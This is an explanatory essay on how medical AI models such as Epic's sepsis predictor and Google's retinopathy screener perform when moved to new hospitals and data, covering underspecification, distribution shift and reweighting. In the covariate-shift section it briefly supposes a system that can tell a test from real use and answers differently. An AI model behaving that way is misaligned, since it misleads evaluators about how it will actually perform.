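Epic released a new version in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, company documents recommended training the model on each hospital's own data before use. Epic also adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset and made the model less dependent on antibiotic orders. It replaced the logistic regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add together the outputs of many small decision trees.

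Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had each tuned the model on their own past patients. They defined sepsis by Sepsis-3 and, for comparison, set the threshold at each site so that the model would flag 60% of the sepsis cases included in the analysis:

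| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis criteria were met | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians recognised sepsis | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that flags 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged encounters that were sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |

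Epic had reported an AUC of 0.83 to 0.86 for this version, and this time the outside results were consistent with that. The second row treats the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture as the point when clinicians recognised sepsis. The AUC fell by at most 0.03, so the new model seems to depend much less on doctors' suspicions than the old one did.

Dutta and colleagues' results are less clear on this point. For Sepsis-3, using only scores from before the first culture or antibiotic order made no difference, but using only those from before the first lactate order reduced the AUC from 0.89 to 0.75. Precision improved, which could happen if sepsis was more common among the remaining patients. The drop in AUC may therefore reflect a change in which patients were included as well as leakage.

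The new model explains only part of the rise in AUC from 0.63 to as much as 0.92. The first Michigan study covered patients admitted to hospital, whereas the four-site study also included people who visited the emergency department and went home, who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis. In Dutta and colleagues' data, they made up 68% of encounters, and the AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. The four sites allow a fairer comparison because the old model was still running there in the background. On the same patients and with the same definition of sepsis, its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new model did better at every site, but at one of them the old model's AUC was as high as Epic originally reported.

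Local tuning may not be the main reason for the improvement either. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without tuning at three hospitals near Boston and found an AUC of 0.86, in the middle of the range for the tuned sites. Since Epic changed the definition, the inputs and the type of model at the same time, we can't tell from these studies how much each change contributed.

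### What a single AUC would still hide

A hospital could not choose an alarm threshold from an AUC range of 0.82 to 0.92 alone. Epic suggested a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation of the new version. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of sepsis cases, so a threshold of 25 would have caught fewer there. At the other three sites, it would have caught more than 60%, but with extra false alarms. Tuning gives each site a slightly different model, and the patients differ too, so there is no reason to expect a score of 25 to indicate the same risk everywhere.

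The AUC also does not reflect how common sepsis is at each site. MetroHealth had the highest AUC, but a smaller share of its alerts were correct than at Oregon, where sepsis was more than three times as common.

The measured performance also depends on how researchers count alerts. Tuttle and colleagues calculated the AUC of 0.86 from the highest score in each hospitalisation. For patients with sepsis, they took that score from the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else from the whole stay. Patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. Alerts more than eight hours before onset did not count as false either. When the researchers instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, and the number of false alerts for every correct one rose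 from six to 24.

Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if a blood count is not yet available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore left out of the calculation any patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site. The share was highest at Michigan, where flagging 60% of the remaining cases means flagging about 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably ill when they arrived, which would have left little time for any warning.

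The definition of sepsis also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody recognised or treated. Sepsis-3, as the four-site study applied it, requires a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics, so the study would count these patients as not having sepsis and any alert for them as a false alarm.

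## What happened when eye-screening systems that matched specialists reached clinics?

Epic's sepsis model was in wide use before outside researchers had reviewed it. Before Google's system for detecting diabetic retinopathy reached clinics, it had much stronger evidence, including a test on patients from another country. Diabetic retinopathy is damage that diabetes does to the blood vessels of the retina. It can cause blindness, but treatment greatly reduces the risk, so screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer anyone with signs of disease to an ophthalmologist.

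### The original study

In *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm*, Gulshan, Peng and colleagues (2016) trained a neural network on 128,175 retinal photographs from the United States and India. A group of 54 ophthalmologists and senior trainees had graded each photograph three to seven times. The network learned to detect referable disease, meaning at least moderate retinopathy or signs of swelling at the centre of the retina. The researchers did not specify which lesions it should look for, and they wrote that the exact features it used were still unknown.

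They tested the network on 9,963 photographs from the American screening network that had supplied some of the training data, and on 1,748 from three French hospitals that had supplied none. Seven or eight ophthalmologists graded each photograph, and their majority view counted as correct. The AUC was 0.991 on the American photographs and 0.990 on the French ones, with no sign of the drop that Zech and colleagues found in pneumonia detection.

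To compare the network with ophthalmologists, the researchers chose a threshold that matched the doctors' specificity of about 98%. At this threshold, the network detected 90.3% of the referable cases in the American photographs. A second threshold, meant for screening, raised sensitivity to 97.5% and lowered specificity to 93.4%. All eight ophthalmologists gave the same answer on only 19.6% of the American photographs with referable disease.

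These scores cover only photographs that the ophthalmologists judged clear enough to grade fully. That left out 1,158 of the American photographs, or about 12%, but only three of the French ones. Gulshan and colleagues also ran an analysis in which an unclear photograph counted as a reason to refer the patient, as it might in a clinic. At the screening threshold, specificity fell to 84.0%, meaning the network would have flagged 16% of the clear photographs without referable disease, compared with about 7% in the main analysis.

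### Eleven clinics in Thailand

Thailand had about 4.5 million patients with diabetes and only 200 retina specialists, according to *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, a 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the images to a specialist elsewhere, and results could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used it.

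The system rejected more than a fifth of the images as too poor to grade. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in bad lighting. At first, every patient with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was hard for people who had no car or could not easily miss work. Nurses were frustrated when they thought a rejected image showed a healthy eye, and some spent time retaking or editing photographs.

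The system also had to upload each image for processing, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse told the researchers that slow uploads had limited the clinic to ten patients in its first two hours, although people had been queuing since early morning.

Google designed the system to reject any image below a set quality, to avoid wrong grades. This is a more direct cause of the rejections than training with high-quality images, which Okolo (2020), in *AI in the "Real World"*, and the MIT Technology Review article both blame. Their explanation also doesn't fit the original study well, because about a quarter of the 69,598 development photographs that Gulshan and colleagues checked for quality were not fully gradable. Google may have trained the Thai version differently.

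### Wrong grades and other failures

None of these problems was a wrong diagnosis. A slow connection would have delayed results from a perfect model just as much. *A Cascaded Edge-Cloud Architecture for Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening* (2026) proposes a design that relies less on the connection. It runs a first check at the clinic and uploads only the images that need a finer grade, though its test used stored photographs.

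The extra travel came from the rule for handling rejected images, which the researchers could change without altering the model. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, writes that the researchers had eye specialists review these images alongside the patient's records instead of referring everyone automatically. This reduced unnecessary journeys.

Rejections are harder to classify. A dark photograph is a case of covariate shift, and withholding a grade is a reasonable response to it. But sensitivity and specificity are usually calculated only on graded images, so a developer can improve both by rejecting more of the difficult images, which leaves nurses and patients to deal with the rejections.

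Accepting poor images also has drawbacks. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* describes a test of a different commercial system, which its developers had built from photographs of dilated eyes. Field workers in India went from house to house with handheld cameras and photographed 11,199 people without dilating their pupils. The system accepted about 35% of the images that were too poor to grade. It identified only 62.7% of the eyes with referable disease, and fewer than a third of the eyes it labelled referable had the disease. Some of the missed patients might still have reached a doctor because the system labelled their images ungradable.

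Handheld photographs can contain enough information for a diagnosis. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* reports a model trained on images that field workers took at 20 Indian sites. It reached a sensitivity of 93.9% and a specificity of 96.0%, but this was an internal validation, so it doesn't show how well the model would work with other cameras or field workers.

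### The accuracy results from Thailand

Google's system had already done well on stored photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. In *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, it detected 97% of referable cases in 25,326 gradable images, compared with 74% for the human graders.

Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, then tested the system on 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites between December 2018 and March 2020. The system gave its results during the visit, and regional retina specialists reviewed every image as a safety measure. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease was 91.4%, compared with 84.8% for the specialists. Specificity was about 95% for both.

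This was probably the rollout that Beede and colleagues observed, because they did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy in Thai clinics, and Paisan Ruamviboonsuk was an author of both papers. If so, the system read images at least as well as specialists while the clinics struggled with rejected images and slow uploads.

The accuracy study could not show whether patients were better off. It excluded people whose eyes staff could not photograph, and 31.5% of those included were referred, for reasons including retinopathy, poor vision and ungradable images. Yuan and Lee (2022), in *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, point out that benefits such as higher attendance at referral appointments were still unproven, and that specialist care might not be available to everyone the system referred.

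Screening can also change the cases a system has to diagnose later. *Longitudinal Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in a Nationwide Screening Program* followed Thai patients through two rounds of screening and found that cases became harder to diagnose. The system's sensitivity for sight-threatening disease fell from 95.0% to 90.1%, probably because the first round had found the more obvious cases, leaving newer and subtler disease for the second.

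### More than 600,000 patients in India

Aravind Eye Hospitals, which had supplied some of the original training images, has used Google's system to screen more than 600,000 people in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Brant, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, checked a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites, using one photograph per patient. The table compares their results with the earlier ones, using the screening threshold for the 2016 study.

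| Photographs | What the system had to detect | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2016 study | Referable disease | 97.5% | 93.4% |
| France, 2016 study | Referable disease | 96.1% | 93.9% |
| Thailand, stored images | Moderate or worse retinopathy | 96.9% | 95.6% |
| Thailand, nine clinics | Sight-threatening disease | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| India, routine use | Sight-threatening disease | 95.9% | 94.9% |

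The targets and patients differ, so small differences between the rows mean little, but accuracy on gradable images clearly carried over well.

In India, the system missed none of the 146 patients in the sample with severe or proliferative retinopathy, the two most advanced stages. It graded four of them as moderate, which was still enough for a referral. With a sample this small, the rule of three implies that the true miss rate could be as high as about 2%. Brant and colleagues estimate that the programme has referred at least 22,200 people with disease this advanced, so at a 2% miss rate it would also have missed about 450. The researchers also dropped images on which their three graders could not agree, and these were probably harder than average.

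The system classified 20.9% of the Indian images as ungradable, compared with 13.1% for the human graders. The system's rate was close to the one that caused so much trouble in Thailand, but staff at the Indian sites took up to three photographs of each eye and dilated the pupils with drops if none was gradable. At many sites an ophthalmologist also examined the patient or reviewed the case remotely, so a rejected image was less likely to leave the patient without an answer.

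Rejections were still a burden because patients with ungradable images were referred. Judging by the system's grades for the sample, these patients made up roughly half of all referrals. The rejection rate was 32.5% for people over 60 and 14.9% for everyone else, so older patients were affected more.

### Moving a heart-risk model across England

The retinopathy studies used different patients, cameras and definitions, so it is hard to measure how much performance changed between settings. *Validation of risk prediction models applied to longitudinal electronic health record data* (Li, Salimi-Khorshidi and colleagues, 2022) made a more controlled comparison, using the records of 1.1 million patients in England to predict who would develop heart failure, stroke or coronary heart disease within five years.

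The researchers' deep learning model, BEHRT, reads a patient's diagnoses, medications, tests and procedures in the order they occurred. They compared it with simpler models, including QRISK3, a widely used formula based on expert-selected risk factors such as age, blood pressure and smoking. They refitted every model to the same records and tested each one on held-out patients from all regions. Then they retrained each model without data from three northern regions and tested it on patients there.

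| | BEHRT, all regions | QRISK3, all regions | BEHRT's lead | BEHRT, new regions | QRISK3, new regions | BEHRT's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.954 | 0.895 | 0.059 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.026 |
| Stroke | 0.957 | 0.874 | 0.083 | 0.932 | 0.865 | 0.067 |
| Coronary heart disease | 0.951 | 0.838 | 0.113 | 0.929 | 0.830 | 0.099 |

BEHRT had a higher AUC than QRISK3 in every comparison, but its AUC fell more under distribution shift. It kept 88% of its lead for coronary heart disease, 81% for stroke and only 44% for heart failure. A hospital choosing between the models would still have picked BEHRT, but for heart failure it could have expected more than twice the improvement it got.

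The comparison may make BEHRT look better than it is. Smoking status was missing for 71% of patients, so the researchers had to fill in a value that QRISK3 depends on. They also excluded patients who had less than five years of follow-up and did not develop the disease, which removed about two-thirds of the people otherwise eligible. The new regions were part of the same national database, so they were a fairly mild test of how well the model works in a new place.

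Li and colleagues also trained the models on patients from 2000 and earlier, then tested them on patients from each year up to 2010. All the models got worse as the gap between training and testing grew. BEHRT still performed best, although its AUC fell by more than those of the traditional formulas. Retraining each year kept the AUCs within 2% but did little to improve calibration, especially for heart failure, whose incidence had changed substantially. Because the researchers needed five years of follow-up to know who had fallen ill, even a newly retrained model reflected an older disease rate.

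BEHRT's AUC in the first test was almost the same for all three diseases, so there was no sign in that test that its lead would shrink most for heart failure. The 2016 retinopathy study had a similar limitation. It showed that the network could read clear photographs from hospitals in another country, and that unclear ones would lead to extra referrals. But its results would have been the same whether the next clinic had a dark room and a slow connection or pupil-dilating drops and an ophthalmologist on call. A hospital could not learn from the study which of these clinics its own would resemble, or whether the system would save its patients a journey or add one.

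## Do models that score higher on familiar data also do better on new data?

A hospital choosing among several models would usually take the one with the best held-out score. This makes sense only if models that do better on familiar data also tend to do better on new data. In some cases, a held-out test can't rank the models.

A diagnostic task might have two useful features, A and B. Feature A matches the right answer in 90% of cases everywhere. Feature B matches it in 90% of cases at the hospitals that supplied the data, but in only 50% where the model will be used. A model that relies only on A and a model that relies only on B will both score 90% on a held-out test, however large it is. In use, the first will still score 90%, but the second will score 50%.

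Models that use both features are just as hard to tell apart. Suppose A and B make their errors independently. On the held-out test, both are right in 81% of cases, only A is right in 9%, only B is right in 9%, and both are wrong in 1%. Now take a model that follows A in a random share q of the disagreements and B in the rest. Its held-out accuracy is

0.81 + 0.09q + 0.09(1 − q) = 0.90

whatever the value of q. In use, its accuracy is

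0.45 + 0.45q + 0.05(1 − q) = 0.50 + 0.40q

so a held-out score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy from 50% to 90%.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many different models with about the same held-out performance. In an underspecified task, a model with the right features would score as well as one with the wrong features, so which one the developer gets may depend on chance. In the pneumonia study by Zech and colleagues, by contrast, recognising the hospital raised the held-out score, so training favoured it, and repeating the training should produce the same fault.

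Even simple models can have this problem. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic using a standard model with two unknowns, the transmission rate β and the number of days D a person stays infectious. Early in an epidemic, infections grow at a rate of β − 1/D per day, so early case counts determine only this difference. The rate is 0.2 both when β = 0.3 and D = 10 and when β = 0.45 and D = 4, so the two versions fit the early data equally well. But at the peak, about 30% of the population is infectious in the first version and about 12% in the second.

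### Training the same model again

A number called the random seed determines the chance elements of training a neural network, such as its starting weights. D'Amour and colleagues trained the same models with different seeds and checked that the models' held-out scores were nearly equal. They then compared them on stress tests, which are cases chosen to differ from the training data in a specific way.

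In one experiment, researchers used ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger network that had first been trained on a much bigger dataset. The table gives the average accuracy on the original photographs, on photographs with added distortions, and on ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in unusual settings. The standard deviations, in percentage points, measure the spread between copies.

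| Test images | ResNet-50, average | ResNet-50, standard deviation | BiT, average | BiT, standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Pixelation | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |

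The held-out scores would not have helped anyone choose a copy that handles distortion well, because their correlations with accuracy on distorted images were all statistically compatible with zero. But most of the accuracy loss was common to all 50 copies, so a luckier seed would not have prevented it. Pixelation lowered the average ResNet-50's accuracy by about 56 percentage points, while the standard deviation between copies was 2.4 points. The experiment may still understate how much models that fit the data equally well can differ under distortion, since changing the seed produces only some of those models.

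The experiments with medical images and health records used fewer models. Ten models for detecting diabetic retinopathy differed only in the seed for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on images from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test set. The new camera's set was smaller (287 images, compared with 3,712), but this was unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the models had similar calibration on all four familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one. The study plots the extra variation relative to the held-out variation, so it is hard to tell how much a clinic would notice.

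The evidence from ten models for skin conditions is weaker. Their accuracy varied more than expected for one skin type (p = 0.03), but the researchers tested four skin types, and at least one of four tests would give a result this extreme by chance about one time in nine.

The experiment with health records covered 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Fifteen models, with five random seeds for each of three network designs, predicted acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. Their held-out scores were between 34.6 and 36.6 on a measure that combines sensitivity with positive predictive value. The researchers then shifted the test records to a different time of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to kidney injury. The scores fell and spread further apart. The changes also reversed some of the models' decisions, and when two models differed only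 in their seed, the reversed decisions were mostly about different patients or different moments.

Some of the fall may be legitimate, because kidney function varies over the day and the removed tests carried real information about the patient. But the models evidently relied on which tests staff had ordered and when, much as Epic's first sepsis model did. Models with nearly equal held-out scores differed in how heavily they relied on this.

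D'Amour and colleagues also directly measured how much models relied on one shortcut, gender stereotypes. They trained 100 language models to work out which person a pronoun refers to, and all scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. They also checked how closely each model's links between gender and occupation followed American employment statistics. The correlation ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, so models with almost the same accuracy differed a lot in how much they used the stereotypes.

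### When the ranking carries over

These experiments deliberately compared models with nearly equal scores. In practice, people often choose between models whose scores are much further apart, and the evidence for those cases is more encouraging.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They took images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them. Every model did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and by 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the order of the models hardly changed, as these examples from ImageNet show:

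| Model | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Original rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

Each extra point on the original ImageNet test came with about 1.1 points on the new one, and for CIFAR-10 the figure was 1.7. This is evidence against the explanation that the drop came from overuse of the original test sets, which researchers had been using to compare models for almost a decade. Overuse should have made recent models gain less on the new images than on the old ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. They could recover the original ImageNet scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest images they had collected.

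In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) looked for the same pattern under larger shifts, in more than 3,000 trained models ranging from simple classifiers to modern neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on new data against its accuracy on familiar data. With both axes rescaled, the points often fell close to a straight line.

The rescaling is necessary because accuracy cannot go above 100% or far below guessing. For example, Recht and colleagues' line for CIFAR-10 in plain percentages would give a model with 43% on the original test a score of zero on the new one, although guessing gets 10%. Miller and colleagues therefore used the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹. It turns a percentage into a position on the normal distribution, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. This stretches the scale near the ends, where moving from 98%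 to 99% halves the number of errors. The relation is then

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = slope × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + offset

The fit was very close for several shifts. The line accounted for 99.6% of the variation between models on the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% on satellite images from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. The fit was looser for wildlife photographs from new camera locations, where the line accounted for 88% of the variation between networks first trained on ImageNet and 54% between those that were not.

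### What a straight line implies

A simple mathematical model shows why a line might appear. Suppose that in the familiar data, positive cases form a round cloud of points centred on μ and negative cases form one centred on −μ, both with spread σ. A linear classifier with weights θ is right with probability Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)). In the new data, let the centre become αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction, and let the spread become γσ. Substituting these gives

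Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy) + (β/γσ) × (θ·Δ / ‖θ‖)

With many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any fixed set of weights, so the last term is close to zero. All the classifiers then lie near a line with slope α/γ.

The drop can still be large. With a slope of 0.7 and no offset, a model that scores 99% on familiar data scores 94.8% on new data, one that scores 95% drops to 87.5%, and one that scores 90% drops to 81.5%. The models stay in the same order, but the best one makes five times as many errors on new data as on familiar data. Its developer could not predict this from its score on familiar data, because estimating the slope and offset requires labelled data from the new setting.

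The derivation also assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the models have learned. In the example with features A and B, the shift affects the feature that some of the models use, so models with the same score on familiar data get very different scores on new data. According to Miller and colleagues, the linear relationship can also fail if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. They tested this by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The line accounted for 44% of the variation between models with ordinary random noise, and 93% when the noise had the same statistical structure as the images.

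The exception closest to medical use was Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to test whether models can detect breast cancer that has spread. The test images came from a hospital that had supplied no training data, and hospitals differ in how they stain and photograph tissue. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. The range was still wide when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs.

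Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found real datasets on which models that scored higher on familiar data did worse on new data. They warn that in these cases, researchers who use scores on familiar data to decide which models to study will miss the models that do best on new data.

Testing a model on one new dataset doesn't settle how it will do on the next one either. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then tested them on seven other datasets for related tasks. One model scored 86.0% on one of these datasets and 49.7% on another, where guessing gets 50%. The researchers compared each model's score on each dataset with the score predicted from its performance on familiar data. Depending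 on the model, doing better than predicted on one dataset sometimes went with doing better on another and sometimes with doing worse. They used only small training sets and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so larger models might be more consistent.

### Patients for whom the ranking reverses

Even when models that score higher on familiar data also score higher on a new hospital's patients as a whole, the pattern may not hold for every group of those patients. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 1,800 models to tell whether a chest X-ray shows any abnormality. The training images came from four public collections and the 71,433 outside images from a fifth. Across the models, accuracy on familiar images had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on all the outside images taken together.

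The researchers then used a method they call OODSelect to look for outside images on which this relation reverses. They recorded whether each model classified each outside image correctly and gave every image a weight between 0 and 1. They adjusted the weights to make the correlation between accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the selected images as low as possible, with a penalty for selecting more or fewer images than requested.

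With 55,000 images, or 77% of the total, they report a correlation of −0.60. On this subset, models with higher familiar scores tended to do worse. The paper's more detailed results give −0.46 for a subset of the same size. They also include two comparisons, one with random images and one with the images that models misclassified most often:

| Images selected | Share of outside images | OODSelect | Random | Most misclassified |
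|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | −0.99 | 0.84 | −0.37 |
| 30,000 | 42% | −0.99 | 0.85 | 0.26 |
| 50,000 | 70% | −0.83 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 55,000 | 77% | −0.46 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 60,000 | 84% | −0.02 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The reversed correlation could be a result of searching for images that break the pattern. The random subsets rule out that using fewer images is enough to reverse the correlation. The most misclassified images suggest that difficulty doesn't explain the reversal either, and the contrast is widest at 50,000 images. But neither comparison involves a search for a low correlation, so they don't show how low a correlation such a search would reach by luck.

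The results on separate test models are stronger evidence against the objection. The researchers used 60% of the models to select the images and 20% to tune the method, then calculated the correlations on the remaining 20%, about 360 models. If the selection had only fitted quirks of the models used for it, it should not have reversed the ranking of other models. The reversal also persisted, though its strength changed, when the test models had different architectures from those used for selection. The search worked better on some datasets than on others. In PACS, a set of photographs, paintings and sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only 6% of the outside images.

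The researchers evaluated the test models on the same images that the method had selected, rather than on held-out images. The study therefore shows that these models share a pattern of errors on those images, but not that the pattern would recur in the hospital's next 55,000 images.

Wrong labels could also contribute. Software extracted the labels from radiologists' reports, and a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. However, models trained on images and text, but not specifically for this task, showed a correlation of 0.94 on the selected X-rays. Wrong labels should have lowered the scores of the better models in that group too. This evidence is limited because the X-rays are public and may have been in those models' training data.

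The 77% figure is also easy to misread. An image that every model classifies correctly raises all their accuracies equally and barely affects the correlation. A large subset can therefore have a negative correlation even if the better models do worse on only a minority of its images. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". That is possible, but a correlation of −0.60 is a tendency across many models and doesn't imply that the best average model ranks last.

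A category of less common conditions of the lung's lining appeared in 68% of the selected patients' X-rays, compared with 61% of all outside images, while the share of X-rays with no abnormality was almost the same. According to MIT EECS, models with better overall performance did worse on patients with these conditions, an enlarged heart or an enlarged central chest cavity. A hospital could directly check how a model does on groups like these, without training 1,800 models.

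### Choosing a fair model and choosing between close scores

A hospital may also want a model that works equally well for different groups of patients. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained 3,456 chest X-ray models on data from one hospital and tested them on data from others. They measured each model's fairness gap, the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model missed disease. The groups differed in age, sex, race, or both sex and race.

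Models with a higher AUC at the first hospital generally had a higher AUC elsewhere, but fairness did not carry over as reliably. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and patient characteristic that the researchers studied, models with a smaller fairness gap at the first hospital tended to have a larger one elsewhere, and in three more the relation was positive but weak. The correlation between the gaps at the first hospital and elsewhere ranged from 0.98 for fluid around the lungs across age groups to −0.50 for pneumothorax across groups defined by both sex and race.

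Yang and colleagues then compared ways of choosing among models with close to the best AUC, using only data from the first hospital. Over 42 outside tests, choosing the model whose internal features revealed the least about patients' demographics led to smaller fairness gaps than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the first hospital. A hospital that buys a proprietary model usually can't use the first method, because it requires access to the model's internal features.

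The ranking by AUC can also change when two models have similar scores. Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two common networks, DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, on X-rays from one American hospital system and tested them on another's. For pneumothorax, DenseNet-121 had a higher AUC than ResNet-50 on familiar data (0.935 against 0.914) but a lower one on the other system's X-rays (0.810 against 0.836). For fluid around the lungs, the two networks' AUCs were within 0.01 of each other on both sets of X-rays.

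The study attributes the reversal to DenseNet-121 having learned where pneumothorax usually appeared in the training images. Heatmaps of the image areas that influenced its answers highlighted the upper right lung in 15 of 18 confident correct detections and in all eight confident false alarms. This explanation is plausible, but the reversal is uncertain. The familiar test had only 202 images, and the 95% intervals for the two networks overlapped at both hospitals. Even with 1,816 X-rays from the second hospital, the study could not determine with confidence which network was better there. It also compared only one trained network of each type, so another random seed might have produced a different order.

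## Under what assumptions does a test result carry over to new conditions?

A held-out score could not separate the models that used features A and B, so anyone who applies such a score to new conditions must also assume something about what has stayed the same. The most demanding assumption is that new cases come from the same distribution as the test cases, which lets Hoeffding's inequality apply directly. A hospital can look for violations by comparing its patients' records with the test data, although matching inputs would not rule out a concept shift. Less demanding assumptions fit more real situations, but they support weaker conclusions or require more knowledge of the new setting.

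### When only the mix of cases changes

Under covariate shift, a new hospital has a different mix of patients, but any given input still carries the same risk of disease. Let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on input x. It depends only on the model's answer and on P(y|x), so it stays the same, unless the system can tell a test from real use and answers differently. The error at the new hospital is

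R_Q = Σ Q(x) e(x) = Σ P(x) × [Q(x)/P(x)] × e(x)

The last expression is an average over the old test cases, each weighted by Q(x)/P(x). Calculating the weights requires inputs from the new hospital but not their diagnoses.

For example, a model might be right for 98% of patients in group A and 60% in group B. If 90% of the test patients are from group A, its overall accuracy is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 60% = 94.2%. To estimate its accuracy at a hospital with equal numbers from each group, each test patient from group B gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and each from group A gets 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56. The weighted accuracy is 79%.

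The new estimate is also less certain, because half of it depends on accuracy in group B. If the test had 1,000 patients, only 100 were from that group. Estimating the two groups' accuracies separately gives a 95% margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points for the original mix and 4.8 for the new one.

A hospital can check the mix of groups in its own records, but it needs diagnoses to check that the model's accuracy within each group is unchanged. Reweighting by age and sex, for instance, would not correct for differences in unrecorded factors such as chest drains.

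### When the test left out some kinds of case

The formula divides by P(x), so it also requires overlap, meaning that every kind of case met in use must have occurred in the test. Suppose 20% of the new hospital's patients are of a kind that the test never included, and the model is right for 94.2% of the rest. Its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 75.4% (0.8 × 94.2%), if it is always wrong about the new kind, to 95.4%, if it is always right about them. Testing more patients of the old kinds cannot narrow this 20-point range. The hospital could test the model on patients of the new kind, or use it only for the other 80% if staff can tell which patients those are.

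With images, it is hard to satisfy both requirements. In Zech and colleagues' pneumonia study, a network could recognise the hospital from almost any X-ray, so almost no image from one hospital could have been mistaken for an image from the other. The weight Q(x)/P(x) would then be close to zero for nearly every test image. Describing each patient by a few recorded facts, such as age and sex, would restore the overlap, but it would make it less plausible that patients with the same description have the same risk at both hospitals.

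Conformal prediction, a method that produces a set of possible diagnoses instead of a single one, has the same requirements. The developer takes labelled cases not used in training and scores how badly the model's output fits the correct diagnosis in each. With 999 such cases and a target of including the correct diagnosis 90% of the time, the cutoff is the 900th smallest score. The set for a new patient includes every diagnosis that scores no higher than the cutoff.

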